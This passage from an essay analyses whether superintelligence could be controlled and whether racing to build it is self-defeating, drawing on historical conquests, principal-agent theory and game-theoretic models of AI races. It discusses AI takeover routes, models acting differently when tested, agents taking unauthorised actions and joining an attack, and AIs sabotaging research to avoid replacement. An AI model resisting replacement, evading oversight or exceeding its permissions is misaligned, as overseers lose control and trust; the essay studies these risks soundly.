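Kokotajlo concluded that a force with a small advantage in technology and cunning could take over a region 10,000 times its size. Critics replied that disease explained much of the Spanish success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, and badly weakened its army. Kokotajlo answered that disease could have removed at most about nine tenths of the defenders' strength, which would still leave a region 1,000 times the size of the force. That assumes an empire that loses 90% of its people keeps 10%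 of its power. It might well keep less, since the survivors may no longer have a working chain of command. Albuquerque had no such help from disease, but he took ports rather than whole civilisations.

The Spanish also had local allies, who greatly outnumbered Cortés's own men. He retook Tenochtitlán with their help in 1521 after a three-month siege, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*. So 600 Spaniards did not defeat an empire alone, which makes the comparison more troubling for anyone worried about AI, because it suggests that an AI could succeed by recruiting people. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

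The Aztecs and Incas did not send or equip the invaders, so their defeat is weak evidence about whether makers can control what they make. The Spanish crown was better placed to control the invaders, and it later curtailed Cortés's power from across the Atlantic because his titles and much of his support still came from Spain.

### States and corporations

Optimists have a stronger case when they point to human-made institutions that are more powerful than any individual. In *The state as a model for AI control and alignment*, Elsner (2024) rejects the common assumption that a superintelligence would be unprecedented. Elsner expects a practical superintelligence to consist of many interacting agents, much as a state combines many different intelligences to achieve what no single person could.

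*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) traces this comparison to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "artificial man", stronger than the people who make it up. Runciman agrees that states and corporations are artificial agents with superhuman powers, but he thinks their advantage is in what they can do. A state can raise an army or build a railway, but it is no smarter than we are. People devise its plans, so other people can usually understand and oppose them, which would not be true of a superintelligence's plans.

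Economists study a more ordinary version of the control problem, known as the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may want different things. Suppose that the manager can gain $g$ by cheating, that auditors catch cheats with probability $p$, and that anyone they catch loses $L$, which includes giving back the gain. Cheating pays on average only if

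$$g > pL.$$

If the manager could gain $1 million by cheating and would lose $5 million if caught, the auditors need to catch only one cheat in five to remove the temptation. They don't have to be as good at running the company as he is.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory, along with the law on people who act for others, to the AI agents that companies now sell. The theory fits these agents fairly well, because a customer who can't follow every step can still check results and withdraw permissions. Both $p$ and $L$ become doubtful with a superintelligence, which might be very good at hiding what it did and has no salary or liberty to lose. Developers could threaten to retrain or delete it, but only while they could still carry out the threat.

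In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) similarly argues that legislatures can safely delegate decisions to central banks because they can monitor the banks, judge their performance and take the powers back. An agent far more capable than its principal would understand the principal much better than the principal understood it. Rost finds that giving a superintelligence limited authority would fail four of six requirements of good government. Better institutions might fix two of these failures. The other two are harder to fix: citizens couldn't follow the system's reasons, and they would be at its mercy even if it always treated them well.

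A principal that is slow or far away can also lose control of an agent of ordinary intelligence. Letters between London and India took months when Robert Clive, an officer of the East India Company, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. Eight years later the company, a trading firm, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Parliament gradually brought it under control, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories. They could do this because the British state remained stronger than the company it had chartered.

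### What kept states within bounds

Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh have proposed applying this kind of constitutional thinking to superintelligence. Inoguchi (2008) described Deudney's earlier book, *Bounding Power*, as a major contribution to the revival of classical political theory. The book is about how republics protect people from both anarchy and a ruler who is too powerful. Whether these methods could restrain a superintelligence depends on why they work on states.

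One reason is that republics divide power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* recounts that in the second century BC, the Greek historian Polybius attributed Rome's stability to the ability of the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies to check one another. The system collapsed about a century later, when generals commanded armies more loyal to them than to the Republic. Dividing power works only while no one has a force that the others can't match.

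A superintelligence might be too powerful for existing institutions to check. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first one and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The president could send the army to capture the data centres, but the superintelligence could defeat it. A person still controls the system in this scenario, but nobody else can restrain that person. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise think that a superintelligence under full control would give its controllers too much power for democratic checks to survive. Rost adds that an extreme gap in capability would weaken several checks at once, because courts, legislatures and regulators all need people who can understand what they oversee.

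Perhaps several superintelligences could check one another instead. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that people who could move from one to another would benefit from the competition. It also argues that even a single superintelligence would have an interest in people's output and so, like a rational autocrat, would not take everything. Suppose that people produce 100 units when their ruler takes nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point that the ruler takes. The ruler would get nothing by demanding everything, but 25 units by demanding half, which is the most it could get. But people who live under a rational autocrat don't control it. The argument also assumes that their work is worth more to the ruler than what it could otherwise do with the land and energy they use.

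States also remained within bounds because their rulers needed people's work. *The perennial alignment problem* mentions Aristotle's observation that the ordinary men who rowed Athens's warships had become indispensable to its navy. Each trireme needed about 170 rowers, and a city that can't fight without its poorer citizens has a reason to listen to them. Elsner draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought that a government's power lasts only as long as enough people support it. Officials can refuse to carry out orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire.

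Machines could take away this protection long before anyone built a superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose influence over the economy and the state, even if no system ever rebels. It argues that formal means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken along with informal ones. Elsner gives a related warning about war, that computers could reduce the number of people who take part in a state's decisions and so destabilise relations between states. An AI would still need people to make chips and run power stations, which would give them some hold over it until those jobs were automated too.

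People have also been able to restrain their rulers because no human is much stronger or cleverer than the rest. *The perennial alignment problem* cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's account of early human groups, in which weaker men banded together and killed tyrants in their sleep. Hobbes thought even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by plotting or joining with others. A superintelligence would by definition end this rough equality, unless people had other AI systems they could trust to help them.

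Division of power therefore has the best chance of surviving. It would require that no system or owner gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Unfortunately, some governments and developers may hope to win such an advantage by racing.

### Power without aims

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive things people have made, and people control them despite being far less powerful. A warhead stays where its owners put it. They can fit it with a lock that needs a code, and it won't look for a way around the lock or persuade a guard to open it. People who worry about nuclear weapons worry about what other people will do with them, or about accidents.

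So great power alone doesn't make something hard to control. The danger in premise 2 comes from combining power with aims and the ability to plan. Nuclear weapons become more like AI when people let machines decide whether to use them, and Rendall and colleagues see a precedent for this in the Soviet "dead hand" system. They also warn that after decades without nuclear war, governments behave as if deterrence will work for ever, and might become just as complacent about AI if the first very capable systems seemed aligned.

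### How much the comparisons can prove

There are real examples on both sides of premise 2: gorillas, Praetorians and Aztecs support it, while central banks, guide dogs and armies that obey elected governments count against it. The dramatic cases are famous because of how they ended, and hardly anyone remembers the guards who stayed loyal. To find out how often armed servants rebel, a historian would have to choose a sample of palace guards without knowing what they did, then count the rebellions. Kokotajlo did slightly better than collecting examples. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar story from the same time and place, and then found Albuquerque, but he was still looking for conquerors who succeeded.

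Even a well-chosen historical case has several causes. According to Macmillan, historians explain the Spanish conquests by a combination of boldness, firepower, horses and divisions within the empires they conquered. Historians don't suggest that the Spanish were more intelligent, so the conquests can't show how much greater intelligence would matter.

A superintelligence might also be too strange to compare with anything. Deudney and Singh, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, write that it "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that people can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the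 danger, but if a superintelligence would be unlike anything people know, the comparison with gorillas is also unreliable.

The most important difference between AI and the historical cases is that AI's makers can work on its motives directly. *Does AI pose an existential risk by default?* summarises an essay in which Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that AI is easy to control. They say that societies already do remarkably well at teaching people to behave, and that developers have a further advantage because they can access the numbers inside a model's network. A sultan could not examine a Mamluk's brain, put him through the same test a thousand times or restore him to an earlier state. The paper objects that even a small failure rate is serious when one failure could be catastrophic, and that people who share their society's values still take bribes.

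Developers have made some progress. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. According to Lawfare, these documents affect which data and examples the companies train their models on and what behaviour they reward. They influence the models' behaviour but don't guarantee it. The models that took unauthorised actions in AISI's July exercise came from these two companies. Rendall and colleagues note that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour as a result, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

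Developers can also set AI systems to check one another, as the branches of a government do. This would help most if the systems had different weaknesses and didn't cooperate against the people relying on them. The attack on Hugging Face gives mixed evidence, since most of the agents joined in but at least one refused. These checks still require some systems with trustworthy motives, which nobody yet knows how to produce reliably.

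## Is building such a system self-defeating?

An act is self-defeating if it destroys the good it was meant to achieve. For example, if a gardener who wants a healthy plant pulls up the seedling every day to check its roots, the seedling dies. An army that loses half its men capturing a fort has not acted in a self-defeating way, because it still gets the fort.

Several writers think that racing to build a superintelligence is like pulling up the seedling. Their argument has two premises:

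1. The winner gets the prize only if it controls the system.
2. Racing makes control less likely.

They conclude that racing forfeits the prize, which might be wealth, military dominance or just safety from a rival.

The conclusion needs more than these premises, because racing also makes a developer more likely to come first. Its chance of getting the prize is

$$P(\text{prize}) = P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{control if first}).$$

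Suppose a careful developer has a 30% chance of coming first and an 80% chance of keeping control if it does. Its chance of doing both is 24%. Hurrying might double its chance of coming first to 60% but lower its chance of keeping control to 50%. Its chance of doing both would then rise to 30%, so hurrying would help. If hurrying lowered its chance of keeping control to 30% instead, its chance of doing both would fall to 18%. In this example, where hurrying doubles the chance of coming first, it is self-defeating only if it cuts the chance of keeping control by more than half. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the chance of doing both is zero however fast the developer moves.

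The second premise is plausible. Rendall and colleagues point out that building general AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, and that a race takes time and resources away from safety research. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the danger as an argument for racing. He wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment when that mattered most. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed the US government would want to use its lead this way, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

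### What the builder gets

Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, observes that current AI systems are capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous but limited in scope. An AI that combined high intelligence, generality and autonomy could replace people entirely rather than help them. Most technologies give their owners power, but in *Control Inversion* he argues that AI will grant less power and absorb more as it approaches this combination. The first developer of a superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all, so being first would only determine who introduced an uncontrollable power into the world.

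Suppose a company lets an AI set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then plan its strategy. Profits rise each time because the AI does these jobs better than the managers did. Eventually the directors approve whatever it proposes, since they can't follow its reasoning and it has nearly always been right. The company has beaten its competitors, but the people who wanted to run a dominant company no longer control it.

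In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre lists four ways a race can end: an agreement or an outside force stops it, one party wins and stops the others, the parties destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Coming first is not enough, because the others will soon have the same technology unless the winner stops them. Aguirre doubts that anyone could do that without starting a war. If several parties reach superintelligence together, he expects that either the AI systems will escape control or hostile powers will end up with extremely dangerous weapons. He adds that if humanity loses control to AI, the American government and the Chinese Communist Party lose control too. A government that helps its national champion win might therefore be helping to bring about its own overthrow.

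If Aguirre is right that an AI's owner first gains power and then loses it as the AI becomes more capable, some level of capability must give the owner the most power. A selfish developer would want to reach that level and stop, so Aguirre's argument gives such a developer no reason to stop earlier. The directors in the example would probably notice that level only after passing it.

### Three barriers for states

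*The Manhattan Trap* applies the argument to countries. Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that they think anyone who wants to race must make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive advantage over the others. The other is that states know this, act rationally and care above all about their survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid the race, because a state would face three barriers to winning it, and the prospect of a decisive advantage makes each one harder to overcome.

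**War** comes first. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would need a superintelligence that could prevent nuclear retaliation. The rival would then have reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think a state could escape this danger in only three ways:

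- Its rivals don't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then they aren't racing to build it, and there is no need to beat them.
- It keeps the project secret. This is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity, and even the Manhattan Project leaked.
- Its rivals expect to win themselves. Then the race is very close, and nobody has time to spare for safety.

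This is also a good reply to Aschenbrenner. A lead long enough to leave time for safety work gives a rival reason to attack. Spies might remove that reason by helping the rival keep up, but then there would be no lead to use for safety.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) make a shorter version of the argument in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, citing President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one in three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that states would fight over AI. They argue that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might fail to destroy the programme, and that it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. They think war would become more likely if the other side's AI were visibly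 undergoing an intelligence explosion. If so, the risk of war is a weak deterrent for most of the race and becomes stronger near the end.

**Loss of control** is the second barrier. A system able to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped, and seeking a decisive advantage also makes escape more likely. The system would have to outclass rival AI systems as well as existing armies, so it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control. If progress were slow, rivals could catch up, steal the results or intervene. Slow progress would therefore be much safer, but much less likely to produce a decisive advantage. This seems to be the strongest part of Katzke and Futerman's case, because it doesn't require them to estimate how likely loss of control is.

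The third barrier is **concentration of power at home**. The people controlling the system, like the head of the DARPA programme in the earlier scenario, could overpower their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions, and they doubt that a project working fast and in secret would get these right. A democracy might therefore beat a dictatorship in the race and become a dictatorship itself. However, this risk deters only countries that have something to lose by it, and a dictator might see the added power as a benefit.

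A state with an 80% chance of getting past each barrier would have a 51% chance of getting past all three. That is a poor chance for a project meant to make the country safe, but the alternative might be worse.

### A 10% risk against a 20% risk

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which building looks rational despite the danger. In their example, the United States is about to develop a superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will. China would then either lose control itself or have the United States at its mercy. American leaders consider being at China's mercy as bad as a loss of control. Building carries a 10% chance of one of these outcomes and holding back carries a 20% chance, so the leaders choose to build.

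The result depends on treating defeat as being as bad as loss of control. To change the ranking, we need to know how often China would lose control. Suppose that its risk is also 10%. If the United States holds back, there is then a 2% chance that China builds and loses control, and an 18% chance that it builds and wins. Let $L$ be the cost of loss of control and $D$ the cost of defeat. Building is the better choice only if

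$$0.10L < 0.02L + 0.18D,$$

that is, if loss of control is less than 2.25 times as bad as defeat. The table sets the cost of defeat at 1.

| Cost of loss of control | Expected cost of building | Expected cost of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Build |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Build |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.24 | Hold back |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.38 | Hold back |

A leader who thinks human extinction is ten times as bad as defeat should hold back, even though defeat is more likely than extinction if she does.

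Her opinion of China's engineers also matters. If she thinks China would lose control half the time, holding back carries the same 10% risk of loss of control as building, plus a 10% risk of defeat. She should then build, no matter how bad losing control would be. Leaders who believe that only their own side is careful can therefore justify racing even if they fear extinction most. The Chinese leaders may believe the same about the Americans.

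The example favors racing in other ways too. It assumes that building first stops China from building, and it leaves out the other two barriers. If leaders considered war and the end of democracy just as bad, and each added a 10% risk, their total chance of disaster would be 27% if they built, compared with 20% if they held back. Reducing the chance of China building from 20% to below 10% would also reverse the original result, even if leaders still feared the same outcome most.

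Whether to risk losing control of AI to avoid defeat depends partly on how bad each outcome would be. When scientists considered whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, as quoted by Katzke and Futerman. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

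Compton's ranking looks right for most wars, because a country can recover from total defeat, as Germany and Japan did, but not from extinction. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, which would make defeat worse, and so closer to extinction. Loss of control also might not cause extinction. But it's hard to see how a patriot could think extinction better for his country than defeat, since extinction would kill his country's people too.

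### An AI and its successor

Any agent, including an AI, that can create a more capable agent faces a version of this problem. Good's intelligence explosion assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such an AI would have a strong reason not to, because the improved system might have different goals and treat its predecessor as a competitor for resources.

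He imagines an AI that a company has trained to make paper clips. It got its early rewards by bending wire, so it has come to value bending for its own sake. If it trains a more capable successor using the same rewards, the successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The company would be delighted, but the first AI would see its metal going to something it doesn't care about, and the successor might destroy it to keep it from interfering.

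Copying the reward doesn't guarantee the same goal, because a system can learn to value something that was only correlated with the reward in training. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could never use.

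An AI might try to avoid the problem by rewriting its own code instead of building a separate successor. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, petersalib replies that the rewritten system might still have different goals, and would then want to keep them. Even exact copies would be competitors to an AI that wants to maximise the wire that it bends itself.

An AI would hold back for these reasons only if it could recognize the danger before it could improve itself, and could improve itself before it could align what it builds. Salib thinks this order is likely because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress would level off at roughly human ability if AI systems could influence it. If alignment turned out to be easier than he expects, AI systems might be willing to improve themselves, but people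 would probably be able to align them too.

AI systems currently have little influence over whether their successors are built. Anthropic's models are already speeding up the development of their successors because people ask them to, and a model can help with research without having any view about being replaced. Salib's argument is about systems pursuing their own goals, and he accepts that people could push AI beyond human ability themselves. He suggests that AI systems might then resist by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing misleading results. This might prevent superintelligence, but developers whose models secretly sabotaged their research would already have lost a good deal of control.

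An AI might also improve itself for the same reason that a country might race. Developers usually stop running old models when better ones arrive. If an AI expected its developer to replace it within months with a system that didn't share its goals, it might think improving itself was worth the risk, because the resulting successor might share them.

### How large is the risk?

The argument so far is mostly based on the assumption that the risk of losing control is large. If a developer instead has a 95% chance of keeping control and the prize is enormous, building the system is a gamble that will probably succeed.

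Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

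These estimates are the opinions of people who know how AI works, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction. They also combine the chance that someone builds such a system with the chance of extinction if they do. If an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that people ever build a dangerous enough AI, and a 5% chance overall that it causes extinction, that implies a 10% chance of extinction if they build it. A developer deciding whether to build needs the 10% figure. The risk might be higher still for a system built in a hurry.

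An answer of 5% or 10% is too low to show that building such a system is self-defeating, but it is far higher than the risk people accept from other technologies. Few passengers would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. More might if the flight were their only escape from something worse, or if the destination were wonderful enough.

### How much risk could the benefits justify?

The economist Charles Jones tried to answer this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time, after which both the growth and the danger end. Let $u(c)$ be the value of living for a year with consumption $c$, and $u'(c)$ the value of a little extra consumption. Society should stop when

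$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{risk rate}} = \frac{10\%}{1\%} = 10.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people become richer, because they have more to lose and benefit less from extra consumption, until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should run it for 40 years. People would then be about 55 times richer, but there would be a 33% chance that everyone had died. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk of everyone dying has reached about 4%.

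On the second assumption, even unlimited wealth would have limited value. Given today's value of 6, a single gamble on infinite consumption would be worth taking only if the risk of extinction was below one in seven, or about 14%. On the first assumption, the value of wealth has no limit. So the experts' 5% or 10% risk could be far too high or quite acceptable, depending on a fact about human wellbeing that economists still dispute.

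Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives. They would then be risking years of life to gain more years, and extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. Someone with 40 years left who could have 80, and who cared only about her own lifespan, would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death. She might hesitate if the same gamble could kill her children, and people not yet born would lose everything if it failed.

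Jones asks what would be best for society as a whole if there were no rivals. In his simple model the danger per year is fixed, so society gains nothing by waiting. But if careful work could reduce the danger, society would need to compare building now with building later. Some people might accept a 5% risk of extinction for a cancer cure, but that risk is much harder to justify if it only brings the cure two years sooner.

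### Gains before the loss

A developer may also gain a great deal before it loses control, because each new model earns money and its makers become rich and famous. An executive who cares only about the next ten years has no selfish reason to avoid losing control in the eleventh, so building such a system isn't self-defeating for him.

This is a serious objection if the argument is about what selfish people will do. But it requires the loss to be slow or distant and the executive to be unusually indifferent to his own future. It works less well for a state that races to secure its long-term survival, because a few years of dominance before its own system took over would not achieve that.

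Losing control might also turn out well, since a system beyond control could still be well aligned. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that even a misaligned general AI would be unlikely to subjugate or eradicate humans, and would more probably cooperate with them or avoid them. Groups with comparable power do often cooperate or avoid each other, because fighting would harm both sides too much. The comparison is less convincing for a superintelligence, since fighting people might do it very little harm. Even if the essay is right, a country that raced in order to dominate others would not get to do so.

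### If AI succeeds us, have we lost?

Some people would not consider it a defeat if AI took over. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity. He has said that we can choose to see such systems as our offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horrified. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier called them "mind children".

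Parents generally hope their children will become independent and outlive them. Similarly, a builder who hopes to create worthy successors achieves her aim if they take over, so building them isn't self-defeating for her. But hardly any government or investor is paying for AI with this aim. They want returns, security or influence, all of which they would lose if AI took over.

Even someone who shares Sutton's hope should care what kind of successors humanity gets. A system that filled the galaxy with paper clips would be more powerful than we are, but it's hard to see why anyone should be proud of it. If racing makes it harder to give a system good goals, it endangers a worthy succession as well as human control. If AI successors are like our children, we also wouldn't normally expect them to kill us. And everyone else on Earth, who never agreed to create them, might reasonably want a say.

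### Why people might build it anyway

Even if all these objections fail and building a superintelligence would destroy what its builders want, they might still build it, because people often do things that defeat their own aims.

Developers may misjudge the odds. If ten developers estimate the risk independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to go ahead, there is a 65% chance that at least one will make that mistake. The least cautious developer then decides what happens to everyone, a problem Rendall and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". Better evidence would help, but nine developers who judge the risk correctly might still be unable to stop the tenth.

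Or builders may understand the odds but fear a rival more than a catastrophe. The American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example know they are taking a 10% risk of catastrophe. Telling them the risk is real won't change their minds, because they have already accounted for it. They would have to believe that the risk was larger, that defeat was less terrible, or that China was less likely to build such a system.

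Aguirre hopes the racers will realise they are in a "suicide race" that nobody can win. In a note to *Keep the Future Human*, he says the superpowers realised this near the end of the Cold War, when they saw that even an unanswered nuclear attack could ruin the attacker by causing a nuclear winter. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. That was 36 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and their countries had about 60,000 warheads between them.

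## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Knowing that nobody can win a race isn't by itself a reason to leave it. If a country does better by racing no matter what its rival does, it will race even while wishing both would stop. This is premise 3, and people who accept it often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

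In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, whereas in a trust dilemma that certainty would be enough to make it stop too.

### Two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and her partner serves ten.

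Confessing is a dominant strategy, because it is the better choice whatever the other suspect does. If her partner stays silent, a suspect who confesses serves no time instead of one year. If her partner confesses, she serves five years by confessing too, instead of ten. Both confessing is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices where neither player gains by changing alone. Yet both suspects would prefer both staying silent to both confessing, since each would serve one year instead of five.

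Some games have an equilibrium but no dominant strategy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but mainly want to be together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend would want to switch shops alone. Neither has a dominant strategy, because where each should go depends on where the other is going.

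The trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, is another game of this kind. The second name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather share a stag, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases hares goes hungry. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the AI race with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the country choosing the row, and the second is the payoff for its rival.

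| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country whose rival holds back gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Its best choice is therefore to do whatever its rival does. (Katzke and Futerman's own table gives the 2 to the country that holds back and the 0 to the one that races. This looks like a slip, because restraint would then be dominant, and they say that each country should race if the other does.)

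Raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this into a prisoner's dilemma:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Race | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is now the better choice whatever the other country does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the payoff for mutual cooperation the "reward" and the payoff for being the only one to defect the "temptation". The two games differ only in which of these is larger, so the dispute about AI depends on whether a country would rather race alone or have both countries hold back.

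Aschenbrenner thinks the temptation is larger, and that the "decisive advantage" superintelligence offers is too great for any arms control agreement to be stable. Katzke and Futerman think the reward is larger, because a country racing alone would still face war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. Someone who accepts premise 2 should find it hard to agree with Aschenbrenner, since a system that escapes control gives its builder no advantage.

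### How much trust does restraint need?

A country in a trust dilemma has to guess what its rival will do. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, holding back is worth $10q$ on average, and racing is worth $2q + (1 - q)$. Holding back is better if

$$10q > 1 + q, \quad \text{that is, if } q > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

A country should therefore hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race, countries could keep an agreement even if their means of checking on each other were far from perfect.

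But the answer also depends on how bad it is to hold back alone. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, the required confidence would rise from 11% to 72%, even though mutual restraint would still be ten times as good as a mutual race. People who fear a Chinese superintelligence think holding back alone is about that bad.

Restraint looks much harder in Katzke and Futerman's other example, where the United States faces a 10% risk if it builds. American leaders should then hold back only if they are more than 90% confident that China will too. Both examples are trust dilemmas, but the trust required ranges from hardly any to almost complete, so calling the race a trust dilemma shows that restraint is possible but not that it is likely.

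### When would a pause pay?

Roussel and colleagues, who include Aguirre, try to say how bad loss of control would have to be before a self-interested country paused. Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review. In their model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing, and four quantities determine the result:

- The **winner's advantage**, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets $1 - W$. At $W = 1$, the winner takes everything.
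- The **cost of loss of control**, $C$, falls on both countries. At $C = 2$, loss of control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- The **capability gap** measures how far one country is ahead.
- **Uncertainty**, $\sigma$, measures how far chance can overturn a lead.

A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. A country that pauses and wins has no such risk. Racing against a paused rival adds 0.15 to a country's lead, and a country with a lead of $d$ wins with probability

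$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\sigma}}.$$

Suppose that the countries are equal, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in disaster. Pausing is the better reply to a paused rival if

$$0.5 \geq 0.82\,(0.85 - 0.15C),$$

which is true once $C$ reaches about 1.6. From that point, a mutual pause is an equilibrium.

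Now suppose the rival is racing. A country that races too gets $0.425 - 0.15C$ on average. If it pauses, it has an 18% chance of winning safely, and the rival wins the other 82% of the time with a 15% risk of disaster. The pausing country therefore gets about $0.18 - 0.12C$. Pausing alone lowers the total risk of disaster only from 15% to about 12%, so it is worth the lower chance of winning only if $C$ is at least 8.9.

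More generally, let $P$ be the chance that the rival would win if both countries made the same choice. A country should pause alongside a paused rival if

$$C \geq \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1 - e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)P - 1,$$

and should pause even against a racing rival if

$$C \geq \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma} - 1\right)P - 1.$$

These formulas give the following thresholds:

| Country's situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
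|---|---|---|
| Equal, uncertainty 0.1 | $C$ above 1.59 | $C$ above 8.86 |
| Equal, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Equal, uncertainty 0.1, winner's advantage 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Ahead by 0.2, uncertainty 0.1 | Always | 1.35 |
| Behind by 0.2, uncertainty 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.4 |

More uncertainty makes pausing easier, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps, because a country that loses has less to fear.

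### Four situations

Roussel and colleagues divide the possible combinations of these quantities into four "worlds". In **Preemption**, the only equilibrium is a race. Two equal countries are in this world if uncertainty is 0.1 and $C$ is below 1.59. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country would race even if the other paused, although both would do better if they both paused.

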